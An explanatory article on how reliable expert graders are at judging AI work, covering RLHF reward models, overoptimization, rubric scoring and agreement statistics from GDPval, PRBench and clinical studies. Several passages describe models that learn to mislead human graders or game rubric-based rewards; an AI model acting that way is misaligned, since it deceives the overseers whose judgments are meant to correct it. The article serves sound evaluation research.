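# How reliable are domain experts as judges of AI-produced work?

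## Why are experts used to check AI work, and what exactly do they judge?

AI developers and outside evaluators hire lawyers, physicians, engineers and other professionals as expert graders, who judge what language models (AI systems that generate text) produce in the graders' own fields. Evaluators use the grades to measure how well a model does professional work. Developers also use them to test whether a cheaper, automatic score can replace the professionals. In both cases the expert's judgment is usually the final check, so no later step corrects it if it is wrong.

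### Work without an answer key

Some AI work can be checked automatically, such as the answer to a mathematics problem with a single solution or a program that can be run against a suite of tests. Developers use such checks in reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model tries many outputs and the high-scoring ones become more likely. Open-ended questions in medicine or science have no check this simple. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the quality of an answer to such questions depends on correctness, completeness, relevance, safety and reasoning.

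Most professional work has no single correct answer. Two good legal memos on the same dispute can rely on different precedents and give different advice. A treatment plan weighs benefits against side effects for a particular patient, and a bad outcome months later does not prove that the plan was bad. A slide deck has to be accurate and suit its audience. For a long time, many evaluators avoided such work and used exam questions with short answers. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) instead collected open-ended problems in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting, with marking criteria from experts. In OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), people from each occupation compared whole spreadsheets, documents and slide decks, and often weighed structure, style and format along with correctness.

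### How human judgments become a training score

Expert grading is slow. Training a model, on the other hand, requires scores for a very large number of outputs. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) gets around this by collecting a limited number of human judgments and training a second model to imitate them. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, divides it into three steps:

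1. Developers train a language model that can follow a user's request.
2. They collect human preferences between outputs, and train a reward model to predict those preferences.
3. They let the language model generate outputs, score them with the reward model, and adjust the language model so that its scores go up.

An early and fairly transparent example comes from OpenAI. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, paid people to read posts from the website Reddit and pick the better of two summaries. They released nearly 65,000 of these comparisons. Their reward model assigns each summary a single number, r, and training adjusts the numbers until differences between them match the labelers' choices:

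P(labeler prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A and B have equal scores, the predicted chance that a labeler prefers A is 50%. If A scores two points higher, it is about 88%. The formula uses only the labelers' choices and has no separate term for whether A is true. Lambert similarly points out that the answer a labeler chose is often not correct, just better than the other answer on the screen, which may also be wrong.

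In the third step, Stiennon and colleagues maximised r minus a penalty that grows as the new model's outputs become less like those of the model it started from. The reward model was trained only on certain kinds of summaries, and its scores become less meaningful as the language model's outputs move away from them.

### Three quantities that can come apart

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, an experiment on whether training on human approval makes errors harder to catch, separate three things that are easy to run together:

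- True quality is what the developer actually wants, such as a correct answer or a sound memo. Researchers usually estimate it with experts who have no time limit, often several of them, which costs too much to do at scale.
- The human verdict is what graders say under ordinary conditions, typically one person working against the clock.
- The training score is an automatic imitation of the human verdict, for instance the output of a reward model.

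Even the untimed experts only estimate true quality. Their estimate is normally the best one available, but it can still be wrong.

In an invented example, a company wants a one-page summary of a forty-page supply contract. Clause 14 lets the customer terminate on 90 days' notice, but only after the second year. Summary A reports this correctly but is stiff and a little long. Summary B reads well and has clear headings, but it wrongly states that the customer can terminate on 90 days' notice at any time. A is much better, because a customer who acts on B could breach the contract. A lawyer with ten minutes to compare the two checks the price and the liability cap against the contract, finds both correct in both summaries, never gets to clause 14, and prefers B. A reward model trained on thousands of such choices might score B at 2.5 and A at 0.5, which amounts to predicting that 88% of graders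 would pick B.

Here the human verdict and the training score agree, but both are wrong. If a second lawyer reads clause 14 of the contract and picks A, the human verdict is right and only the training score is wrong.

A training score can also diverge from human judgment because of flaws in the scoring itself. Stiennon and colleagues had people make small edits that improved summaries, then checked whether their larger reward model scored the edited versions higher. When the edit shortened the summary, a separate group of people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. The reward model was more biased toward longer summaries than the labelers, who may have had some of that bias too.

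### Experts as a gold check

The training score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the quality the developer wants. A proxy tends to become a worse measure once people make it their target, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. A rising training score is therefore weak evidence that the work is improving, so developers also need a gold check, a more trusted measurement that the training did not optimize for.

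Stiennon and colleagues used human labelers to test what happens when a summarisation model is optimised against a reward model. They trained a range of models, using a strong penalty to keep some close to the starting model and letting others move much further from it to raise the reward model's score. Labelers then compared each model's summaries with summaries written by people. With light optimisation, the labelers liked the summaries more. With heavier optimisation, their approval fell below what the reward model predicted, and eventually higher reward scores went with lower human preference, a decline that the training score alone would not have shown.

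Human labels are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a second reward model as the "gold" standard in place of people. Researchers still do this. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), for example, grades the model's answers every 20 training steps with both the AI judge that supplies the training score and a stronger judge from a different model family. The paper concedes that the stronger judge is not ground truth, but argues that it can still be useful because a fixed bias would shift all its scores by the same amount, and so could not make them fall while the training judge's scores rise.

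By the same reasoning, a physician who is always a little too generous can still notice when a model starts to get worse. But this holds only if the expert's error stays constant during training. Suppose the expert and the training score both overrate polish, and training makes the outputs more polished. The expert's error then grows as the score rises. The score and the expert's ratings both go up while true quality stays flat or drops, so the gold check shows a gain that never happened. The ten-minute lawyer in the contract example would be this kind of gold check.

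The training score comes from human verdicts, so it inherits the weaknesses of the people who gave them, as Wen and colleagues note. An expert who checks the work afterwards is also human and may share those weaknesses. The expert's verdict is a real check only if the expert has some advantage over the earlier judges, such as deeper knowledge, more time, or access to the source documents, and a professional title without any of these adds less than it seems to.

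Stiennon and colleagues describe an earlier project in which this difference mattered. Labelers rated a model's summaries highly, but the researchers who had commissioned the work thought the same summaries were fairly poor. More ratings from the same labelers would not have exposed the problem. In their own project, Stiennon and colleagues trained labelers with detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and kept measuring how often labelers and researchers agreed.

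AI judges run into the same difficulty. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical questions using scores from a weak AI judge, and checked the results with a panel of three stronger AI judges. During training, the share of the weak judge's newly credited marking criteria that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65%. The panel caught those errors, but Mahmoud and colleagues do not rule out others that the panel and the weak judge share.

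### Three forms of grading

In a pairwise comparison, the grader says which of two pieces of work is better. In some interfaces, the grader also rates how strong the preference is. Lambert gives the example of a five-point scale from a strong preference for A to a strong preference for B, with a tie in the middle, and notes that a scale with an even number of points rules out ties. The usual summary is a win rate, the share of comparisons in which one side's work is preferred, which is hard to interpret without knowing how ties were counted. A model with 40 wins, 20 ties and 40 losses against human professionals has a win rate of 40% if only wins count, and 60% if ties count in its favour. Comparisons are also purely relative, so one summary of a document can beat another even when both misstate the same clause.

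Rubric scoring grades each piece of work separately against a list of criteria, usually with points attached, and the score is the points earned divided by the points available. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) provides a large set of expert-written criteria for open-ended tasks in law and finance, and notes that researchers were also exploring rubrics as a source of training scores. Often an expert writes the criteria and an AI model marks the work, so work "graded against an expert's rubric" may not have been graded by an expert.

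A summary's score depends heavily on how the rubric is worded. Suppose a rubric for the contract summary gives 2 points for naming the parties and the term, 2 for the price, 3 for covering termination and 1 for plain language. The misleading summary B covers termination, so it can score 8 out of 8. If the third criterion instead requires the summary to say that the customer may terminate only after the second year, B drops to 5.

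Mahmoud and colleagues found that the grading method can reverse a result. They used strong AI judges to compare a medical model before and after it was trained on rubric scores. Judges given the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges asked about general quality without the rubric preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The trained model's answers had become more complete, but also less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. No physician graded these answers, so the study doesn't show which method works better when humans grade.

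The third form is a right-or-wrong verdict, in which the grader accepts or rejects the work. Wen and colleagues used it and gave graders up to three minutes to judge an answer about a text and ten minutes to judge a program. Its main advantage is that it shows graders' errors most clearly, because researchers can count them. The false positive rate is the share of wrong work that graders accept as right. For example, a lawyer who sees 50 wrong summaries and accepts 20 of them has a false positive rate of 40%. Someone must already know which summaries are wrong to compute this rate, so verdicts work best on tasks with a settled answer, where experts are least needed.

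### Reliability and validity

Each form of grading can lack reliability or validity, terms that researchers borrow from the social sciences. Grading is reliable if repeating it gives the same result. *SPHERE* (2025), a checklist for evaluating systems that people and AI use together, counts stability over time and consistency between versions of a test as reliability, and treats agreement between graders as part of the same concern. Grading is valid if it measures the quality it is meant to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) links each term to a kind of error. Random error, which varies from one grading to the next, reduces reliability, while systematic error, which pushes every grading the same way, reduces validity.

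A simple model shows why the first does not guarantee the second:

verdict of one grader = true quality + shared error + individual error

Suppose summary B deserves 4 out of 10, hurried lawyers overrate it by 3 points on average, and their individual grades vary around that average with a standard deviation of 2. One lawyer's grade will then be 7, give or take 2, and the average of 25 lawyers working independently will be 7, give or take 0.4. Adding graders makes the result far more repeatable but leaves it 3 points too high. A reward model fitted to thousands of verdicts should similarly smooth out individual quirks but keep the error that graders share.

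How much this matters depends on the size of the shared error. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while data from AI judges has low noise and high bias. If that held for professional work, adding more graders would solve most of the problem. But the rule describes preference data in general, and it seems risky to assume it applies when every hurried reader skips the same clause on page 31.

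If lawyers would reverse their own verdicts the next day, those verdicts cannot be tracking quality closely. Rough agreement is therefore necessary, but it is not enough. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, observe that several indicators may agree because they share a bias or a convention, so their agreement supports validity only alongside an account of why they measure the intended property. Their example of such an account is diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. It has a clinical definition and leaves visible signs on the retina, so there is good reason for ophthalmologists' readings of retinal photographs to track it. The overall quality of a legal memo has no comparable definition.

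Graders can agree with one another and still be judging something other than what the researchers meant to measure. Chehbouni and colleagues cite a review of twenty years of human evaluation of computer-generated text, which found vague instructions and quality criteria that researchers defined inconsistently or not at all. They argue that an automatic judge's high correlation with human judgments is poor evidence in its favor if those judgments are not valid. Stiennon and colleagues addressed this problem by defining quality before anyone graded. They defined a good summary as one that faithfully conveys the original post to a reader who will see only the summary. Summary B fails by that standard because its reader would be wrong about when the contract can end.

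## How often do professional graders agree with one another?

Researchers can test whether graders are reliable by giving the same work to two or more of them separately and comparing the verdicts. In OpenAI's GDPval, which compares AI and human work across 44 occupations, two professionals from the same occupation agreed about 71% of the time. Two people who voted without looking at the work could agree about half the time. Corrected for chance, agreement in GDPval is roughly 0.4, on a scale where 0 is what guessing would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. Experts in law, finance and counselling have mostly shown higher agreement, but on narrower questions.

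### How GDPval collected its verdicts

Patwardhan and colleagues had professionals write tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable that a professional made in response. The full collection has 1,320 tasks, and the published human grading covers a public subset of 220, five for each occupation. These would each take a professional almost seven hours on average.

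The graders in GDPval were other professionals from the same occupation. They saw the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, then ranked the deliverables and justified the ranking in writing. A comparison took over an hour on average, and 109 minutes when the grader was new to the task. Most expert grading of AI work is probably more hurried, so it is hard to blame disagreement between these graders on haste.

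Each model attempted each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt against the human deliverable. That makes nine verdicts per task and 1,980 per model, or about 2,000 hours of professional time. The nine verdicts can differ because the model did well on one attempt and badly on another, or because graders disagreed about the same attempt. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore measured agreement only between graders who judged the same attempt.

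The grading was not fully blind. The researchers removed model names from the filenames but left the content alone. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes called itself Grok, so a grader could sometimes guess which deliverable came from an AI. If two graders recognise the AI's work and both distrust AI, they will agree for a reason unrelated to quality. The measured agreement could therefore be somewhat higher than fully blind grading would have produced.

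### What 71% agreement means

Patwardhan and colleagues turn each verdict into a number, H. It is 1 if the grader prefers the model's deliverable, 0 if the grader prefers the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders of the same deliverable is then

agreement = average of 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

Agreement between two experts averaged 70.8%, compared with 65.7% between an expert and an automated grader. The automated grader was a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI adapted to imitate the experts' comparisons. The researchers scored two identical verdicts as 1, two opposite verdicts as 0, and a tie against a preference as 0.5. They averaged these scores over every pair of graders who judged the same deliverable, and then over deliverables. Both percentages exclude 12 of the 220 tasks, which the automated grader could not handle reliably.

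The 71% figure is the average share of grader pairs that agree, not the share of graders on the same side. If three graders judge each deliverable and never call a tie, a two-to-one split means that only one of the three pairs agrees, so the deliverable contributes 33% to the average, not 67%. Under that assumption, an average of 70.8% would mean that all three graders gave the same verdict on about 56% of deliverables and split on the other 44%.

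Suppose that, for each pair of deliverables, 82% of a profession preferred one and 18% preferred the other. Two members chosen at random would then agree about 71% of the time, which matches the figure. So the graders usually lean one way, but a single grader would quite often be in the minority.

The formula also combines two different kinds of disagreement. Out of 100 pairs of verdicts, 71 identical pairs and 29 contradictory ones give 71%, as do 42 identical pairs and 58 in which one grader called a tie and the other had a preference. GDPval's number would be much less worrying in the second case, but graders would have to call ties very often.

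A separate experiment in GDPval gives some idea of how often graders really contradict one another. Patwardhan and colleagues took tasks on which GPT-5's deliverable had lost to the human's and asked other experts how serious the failure was. In 23% of the ratings, the new expert thought the model's work was better. To say so, they had to choose an option worded as a disagreement with the original grader, so they apparently knew the original result. This might have made some of them reluctant to overturn it, in which case 23% is an underestimate.

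The most common rating in that experiment was that the model's work was acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 29% of ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic". Many of the model's losses were evidently narrow, and one would expect professionals to disagree more often about narrow losses.

Some of this disagreement may be legitimate. One accountant may care most about a complete audit trail and another about a summary that the client can follow. Comparing different graders cannot separate settled differences in priorities from carelessness. Giving the same grader the same pair again some months later would help, because graders with settled priorities should repeat their verdicts more often than careless ones.

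### Subtracting the agreement that chance would produce

Chance-corrected measures ask how much of the possible improvement over guessing the graders achieved:

corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often graders give each verdict. Suppose, for example, that 45% of all verdicts are wins for the model, 10% are ties and 45% are losses. Two graders who ignored the work and drew their verdicts at random in these proportions would both say "win" 20.25% of the time, both say "loss" 20.25% of the time, and both say "tie" 1% of the time. In another 18% of cases, exactly one would call a tie, which earns half credit and adds 9 percentage points. Chance agreement would therefore be 50.5%.

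With this split, GDPval's experts score (70.8 − 50.5) / (100 − 50.5), or about 0.41, which means their agreement was roughly two fifths of the way from chance to perfect. Values from 0.41 to 0.60 are commonly labelled "moderate", although the cut-offs are arbitrary.

The correction also changes how the automated grader compares with experts. Patwardhan and colleagues describe its agreement with experts as only 5% below the agreement between experts. If the same split holds for the grader's verdicts, its corrected score is 0.31 against the experts' 0.41, so the gap of five percentage points is about a quarter of the agreement the experts achieved beyond chance.

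Patwardhan and colleagues did not publish a chance-corrected agreement figure. They say that Cohen's kappa, Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha are less directly applicable because their graders' scores are ordered. The objection is valid for the basic version of Cohen's kappa, which gives the same weight to a disagreement between a tie and a win as to one between a loss and a win. It also applies to the usual form of Fleiss' kappa, which extends chance correction to more than two graders.

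Some measures that correct for chance agreement also account for how far apart two verdicts are. Weighted kappa gives partial credit to near misses, and Krippendorff's alpha has a version for ordered scores that also handles several graders and missing verdicts. The GDPval formula is the "observed agreement" part of a weighted kappa. Its credits of 1, 0.5 and 0 are those that weighted kappa uses for three ordered categories when the penalty grows in proportion to the distance between verdicts. The formula lacks only the chance term, which the researchers could have calculated from the verdicts they already had.

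### Why agreement falls as models catch up

In GDPval, experts agreed most, both with one another and with the automated grader, when judging the weakest models. Patwardhan and colleagues explain that graders can more easily tell a weak model's work from a professional's, and rarely prefer it. Almost any accountant will reject a spreadsheet that has no formulas and is missing half the requested tabs. If the AI's spreadsheet and the human's are both sound, the verdict depends on smaller details, which graders weigh differently.

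Part of the pattern is arithmetic, though. If a model loses nearly every comparison, graders will agree often even when they don't look closely, because almost every verdict is "the human's is better." The table applies the GDPval formula to four invented splits, and its last column gives the corrected agreement if observed agreement were 70.8% in each.

| Wins / ties / losses for the model | Agreement by chance | Corrected value of 70.8% |
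|---|---|---|
| 10% / 10% / 80% | 75.0% | −0.17 |
| 30% / 10% / 60% | 55.0% | 0.35 |
| 45% / 10% / 45% | 50.5% | 0.41 |
| 75% / 10% / 15% | 68.5% | 0.07 |

Agreement of 70.8% would be worse than guessing for a model that loses 80% of its comparisons, but moderate for a model evenly matched with the professionals. The models behind the overall GDPval figure were not evenly matched with them. Graders preferred GPT-4o's work in only 12.5% of comparisons and GPT-5's in 39.0%. The second row may therefore describe a typical model in that test better than the third does, and it would put the experts' corrected agreement at about 0.35.

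Graders can agree with one another even when models and professionals win equally often. If a model were clearly better than the human on half the tasks and clearly worse on the other half, its win rate would be 50%, yet graders would agree on almost every task. Agreement falls only when the two deliverables on a given task are close in quality or good in different ways. Agreement did fall for stronger models, which suggests that their work was comparable to the professionals' on individual tasks, rather than much better on some and much worse on others.

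Models have since improved well beyond those for which Patwardhan and colleagues measured agreement. The best model in their 2025 paper, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. Their 2026 conference poster put the top model at roughly 74%, and OpenAI's April 2026 announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5.5*, reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. All these figures count ties in the model's favour. Epoch AI, a research group that republishes the results, notes that the public leaderboard reports wins separately from wins plus ties. This is useful because the agreement expected by chance would differ between a model that mostly ties and one that mostly wins.

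The 70.8% figure comes from comparisons with 2025 models and should not be applied to these newer ones. At 84.9% wins or ties, graders prefer the human's work in only about 15% of comparisons. The last row of the table shows how this could affect agreement: verdicts are lopsided again, this time in favour of the AI, so chance agreement goes back up. Raw agreement might well rise above 71% even if graders were no better at telling good work from bad, and a repeat of exactly 70.8% would be close to what guessing would produce.

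The comparison with humans has also become harder to follow over time. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the July announcement of the next generation, lists results on a variant called GDPval-AA v2 in its table of professional benchmarks. The scores are Elo ratings, which rate models relative to one another. GPT-5.6 Sol has 1,747.8 and Claude Fable 5 has 1,759.6, but readers can't tell from these ratings alone how often a professional would prefer either model's work to a colleague's.

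### Law and finance

GDPval's graders give an overall preference, which leaves professionals the most room to differ. *PRBench* gave its legal and financial experts a narrower question. Two experts and three AI judges read answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 101 tasks and marked whether each answer met each criterion in the rubric. The two experts agreed with each other at a Cohen's kappa of 0.589. Two of the AI judges agreed with the experts about as well, at 0.603 and 0.605, and the third agreed less, at 0.535.

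An agreement of 0.589 is clearly higher than any figure the GDPval data are likely to support. But *PRBench* required each criterion to cover a single point, to be true or false, and to be objective enough that most readers would agree on whether an answer meets it. For example, a criterion might be that the answer mentions a particular filing deadline. The 0.589 is therefore lower than one might hope, since experts still differed fairly often over criteria that other experts had written to prevent such differences.

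*PRBench* also reports a much higher number, 93.9% agreement between experts on whether the criteria themselves were valid. An independent expert read the finished rubric and marked each criterion "agree" or "disagree". The people who produced the rubric had in effect already approved all of it. When one side always gives the same answer, observed agreement equals chance agreement, so kappa is zero whatever the other side answers. The 93.9% is better read as an acceptance rate, meaning that a second professional objected to about one criterion in sixteen, and it cannot be compared with 0.589 or 70.8%.

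HealthBench is OpenAI's collection of 5,000 health conversations, with 48,562 criteria for marking the answers. *PRBench* compares its judges' agreement with HealthBench's using macro F1, which rewards one judge for matching another both on the criteria an answer meets and on those it misses. *PRBench*'s two experts scored 0.813, and the paper states that its scores, both between experts and between experts and AI judges, are higher than those reported for HealthBench. HealthBench's physicians therefore seem to have agreed with one another less than *PRBench*'s lawyers and financiers did. This does not show that medicine is harder to judge, because the criteria also differed and macro F1 does not explicitly correct for chance agreement.

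### Emotional support

Agreement can also vary a great deal within one group of experts. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, studied how AI models reply to people in distress. They recruited two clinically trained graders from a university counselling programme, who independently marked 60 replies to posts from Reddit. The graders recorded whether certain behaviours were present and how strong they were, and the researchers combined these into three scores:

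- Soothe covers comfort, such as telling the person that their feelings are understandable. The two experts reached a kappa of 0.80.
- Reframe covers offering another way to see the situation. The experts reached 0.69.
- Endorse covers agreeing with the person's own account of what happened and who was to blame. The experts reached only 0.40.

These are weighted kappas in which the penalty grows with the square of the distance between two scores, so small differences lower them only slightly. With 60 replies, they are also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for Endorse runs from 0.04, almost no agreement beyond chance, to 0.64, a respectable level.

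Chi and colleagues point out that warm language makes agreement with someone's interpretation hard to tell apart from sympathy for their feelings, which helps explain why Endorse was difficult. Suppose someone writes that their sister ruined their birthday on purpose. The reply "You have every right to be hurt" comforts the person, but it could also suggest that the sister meant to do harm. Chi and colleagues also chose replies to cover both low and high levels of Endorse. Graders find it easier to agree when a sample contains clear extremes, so agreement might have been even lower on an ordinary mix of replies.

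Professional training seemed to improve agreement. In the same study, 94 members of the public applied a simplified version of the scheme to replies from the same pool. Their reliability on a comparable scale was below 0.3 for Soothe and Reframe, and only 0.08 for Endorse, the behaviour that had also divided the experts most.

Chi and colleagues also compared two AI judges with the average of the two experts. For Endorse, the AI judges' kappas were 0.63 and 0.65, while the experts' kappa with each other was 0.40. Part of this gap arises because averaging cancels some of each expert's quirks, which makes the average easier to agree with than either expert alone. If kappa is treated as a correlation, a third expert no better than the first two should score about 0.48 against their average, compared with 0.40 against either one. With so few replies, the rest of the gap could easily be chance.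 Chi and colleagues warn against concluding that the AI judges outperformed the experts.

A claim that an AI grader agrees with experts "as well as experts agree with each other" is fair only if both agreement figures compare one judge with one other judge, as they do in GDPval and *PRBench*.

### Clinicians, and the problem of lopsided scores

*Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues, October 2026) provides a detailed data set on clinicians and describes a tool for grading AI output on health topics. Graders score each piece of work on ten qualities, including accuracy, safety, completeness and empathy, using a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They can also mark a quality as not applicable.

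Fifteen clinicians used a four-point scale to grade 250 pieces of work, 200 from AI models and 50 from Reddit users tagged as physicians. Four doctors graded answers to health questions, four pharmacists graded images and videos, three pharmacists graded answers to professional education questions, and four oncologists graded letters to other physicians. Two clinicians gave exactly the same response between 30.8% and 53.4% of the time, depending on the group. When the researchers merged the four points into "agree" and "disagree", responses matched between 59.3% and 79.6% of the time.

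Cornelisse and colleagues infer that much of the variation was in the strength of ratings, not their direction. That seems right, but merging categories also raises chance agreement. If 90% of ratings are favourable, two clinicians who rate at random will agree 82% of the time (81% both favourable, 1% both unfavourable). Several models in the study did receive favourable ratings more than 90% of the time on most qualities, although the Reddit replies did much worse. We can therefore learn little from the merged percentages alone about how far the clinicians' judgment went beyond a general willingness to approve.

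The scoring procedure may also have contributed to the disagreement. Each clinician had to imagine an expert's ideal output and then score the work with that in mind. Two clinicians who imagined different ideals could both follow the instructions exactly and still give different scores. When asked afterwards how confident they were in forming such an ideal, three of the fifteen said "very confident", four "confident" and eight "somewhat confident".

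To correct for chance agreement, Cornelisse and colleagues used Gwet's AC2 and found values between 0.49 and 0.80. They chose it because it is less sensitive than kappa to lopsided scores. *IPF-RAG*, a study of AI-written treatment plans for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a lung disease, used the same statistic and found agreement of 0.805 between physicians. Its scores were also lopsided, mostly between 3 and 5 on a five-point scale.

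These values look much better than GDPval's 0.41 or the 0.589 from *PRBench*, but Gwet's statistics estimate chance agreement differently, which can change the score greatly. The two clinicians who rate at random and are favourable 90% of the time agree on 82% of the work. Kappa takes chance agreement to be 82% as well, so they score 0. AC1, the simplest of Gwet's statistics, calculates chance agreement as 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%, which gives them a score of 0.78.

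Kappa has a defect too, which makes Gwet's approach less absurd than it sounds here. Suppose two careful graders each misjudge 5% of the work at random. If half the work is good and half is bad, their kappa is 0.81. If 90% of it is good, their kappa falls to about 0.61, though they are just as careful. A low kappa on mostly good work may therefore be due more to the mix of good and bad work than to careless grading. This is the argument for using AC2 on treatment plans that are nearly all decent.

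Neither statistic shows clearly how well graders agree when scores are very lopsided. A more direct measure is how often a second grader also rejects work that the first has rejected. This rate is 10% for the two clinicians rating at random and about 66% for the two careful graders on the batch that is 90% good. Evaluators of medical or legal work usually care most about the few bad items, and this rate measures agreement on those items.

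Studies can also report agreement using measures that almost always give a high figure. One is the share of items on which at least two of three experts agree. If there are only two possible answers, two of the three must agree, so the figure is 100% however the experts answer.

Agreement between at least two of three experts is easy to reach by chance, even with three answer options. If the experts chose at random among three equally popular answers, at least two would match on about 78% of items. With a hypothetical split of 70%, 20% and 10%, at least two would match on about 92%. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, would be about 0 in both cases.

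## Does agreement among experts mean that they are right?

Agreement between experts is good evidence that they are right only if they would have made different mistakes had they been wrong. Two lawyers who overlook the same clause will agree about the contract summary, and so will a third who reads the same way. Researchers have sometimes been able to compare experts' judgments with the truth or with later outcomes. In several of these comparisons, most of the experts made the same errors, so asking more of them would not have helped. In others, experts caught faults that automatic tests had missed.

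### Why experts disagree

Some disagreement comes from carelessness, as when one lawyer misses a clause that another finds. If such mistakes are fairly rare and different lawyers make them on different documents, the majority will usually be right.

Professionals also hold different standards. Accountants, for example, disagree about whether an audit trail or a readable summary matters more. In such cases, a majority vote shows which standard is more common among the graders the developer hired. That is useful if those graders resemble the eventual customers, but it does not make the minority wrong.

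Finally, some questions have no settled answer. Suppose two memos predict different outcomes for a type of clause that no court has ruled on. Careful lawyers with the same standards can disagree about which memo is better, because the existing cases do not settle the question. A later ruling might show that the minority was right, or the question might never reach a court.

Researchers can separate these causes by repeating the grading months later. They can also record each grader's verdict, let the graders read one another's reasons, and then record the verdicts again. Disagreement from carelessness should mostly disappear once someone points out what a grader missed, while disagreement from different standards should remain. Researchers need to keep the first verdicts, though, because a persuasive grader can also talk the others into a mistake.

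### What a larger panel can and cannot fix

Suppose that every item has a right verdict and that graders choose between two options. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that one grader's mistake on an item does not make another's more likely. If each grader is right with probability p, two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

GDPval's 71% agreement would then imply that each grader is right about 82% of the time (p ≈ 0.824). The 71% fits equally well if nobody is wrong and 18% of the profession has different priorities. Agreement would also be 71% if every grader were wrong 82% of the time, since swapping p and 1 − p does not change the formula.

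In the favourable case, graders are right 82% of the time. If their errors are also independent, a panel of three that decides by majority is right on about 92% of items (all three members are right on 56%, and exactly two on 36%). A panel of nine is right on almost 99%. A developer could then reach nearly any accuracy it wants by hiring more graders.

Now suppose that 15% of items contain a flaw that fools every grader, such as a citation to a real case that does not support the point. A panel of any size can then be right at most 85% of the time. For agreement to remain at 71%, each grader must be right on about 78% of the other items. Both columns of this table are therefore consistent with 71% agreement.

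| Graders on the panel | Accuracy with independent errors | Accuracy if 15% of items fool everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82% | 66% |
| 3 | 92% | 75% |
| 5 | 96% | 79% |
| 9 | 99% | 83% |
| Very many | nearly 100% | 85% |

The rate of unanimity does not help to tell the columns apart either, since a panel of three is unanimous on about 56% of items in both. With independent errors, only 1% of those unanimous verdicts are wrong. With the convincing flaw, 28% are wrong, because every item that fools everyone produces a unanimous verdict. This makes the panel a little more reliable when it splits two to one (78% right) than when all three members agree (72% right).

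A shared error can raise agreement. If graders stay at 82% accuracy on ordinary items and the convincing flaw appears in 15% of the work, agreement rises from 71% to 75% while each grader's accuracy falls to 70%. A developer who saw agreement rise after a new model came out might conclude that the graders had improved, when the model's errors had become harder to see. RLHF could make errors harder to see because it rewards any error that graders accept, though researchers dispute how often this happens.

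The 15% figure is invented. To find the real one for a given kind of work, researchers need a source of truth other than the graders.

### Research ideas, before and after somebody tried them

Two studies from Stanford University come close to measuring a shared error directly. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) asked 49 language technology researchers to write one research proposal each. An AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated and ranked 4,000 ideas on each of seven topics, and the study used the top-ranked ones. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in a uniform style. In a small test, experts who tried to tell the AI's proposals from the human ones were right half the time.

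Seventy-nine experts reviewed the proposals, spending an average of 32 minutes on each review. They gave the AI's ideas 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. Overall scores were close, at 4.85 for the AI's ideas and 4.68 for the human ideas.

The reviewers did not agree much. Si and colleagues split each idea's reviewers in half, used one half's scores to pick the best and worst quarter of ideas, and checked whether the other half sorted those ideas the same way. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. On the same measure, reviewers of finished papers reached 66.0% at one large AI conference and 71.9% at another.

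Such low agreement suggests a lot of individual error, which a larger panel would average out. The follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), also found a shared error. It randomly assigned each of 43 researchers one idea to carry out, either an AI's or a human's. The researchers each spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and writing a short paper. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas had come from.

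| Average score out of 10 | Proposal only | After the experiments | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI ideas, overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | −1.98 |
| Human ideas, overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | −0.63 |
| AI ideas, effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | −1.88 |
| Human ideas, effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | −0.05 |

The AI's ideas went from a lead of about 0.8 points overall to a deficit of about 0.6. With only 43 projects, the final deficit could be due to chance, but the 1.3-point swing is probably too large to be. If the later reviews are closer to the truth, the original reviewers shared an error of about 1.3 points in favour of AI ideas.

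Luck probably accounts for a small part of the fall. The AI ideas in the follow-up had averaged 5.38 as proposals, while the full set of 49 top-ranked AI ideas had averaged 4.83. Some of the follow-up ideas may have had generous reviewers the first time, in which case new reviews would have lowered their scores anyway. This could explain at most about half a point of the nearly two-point drop.

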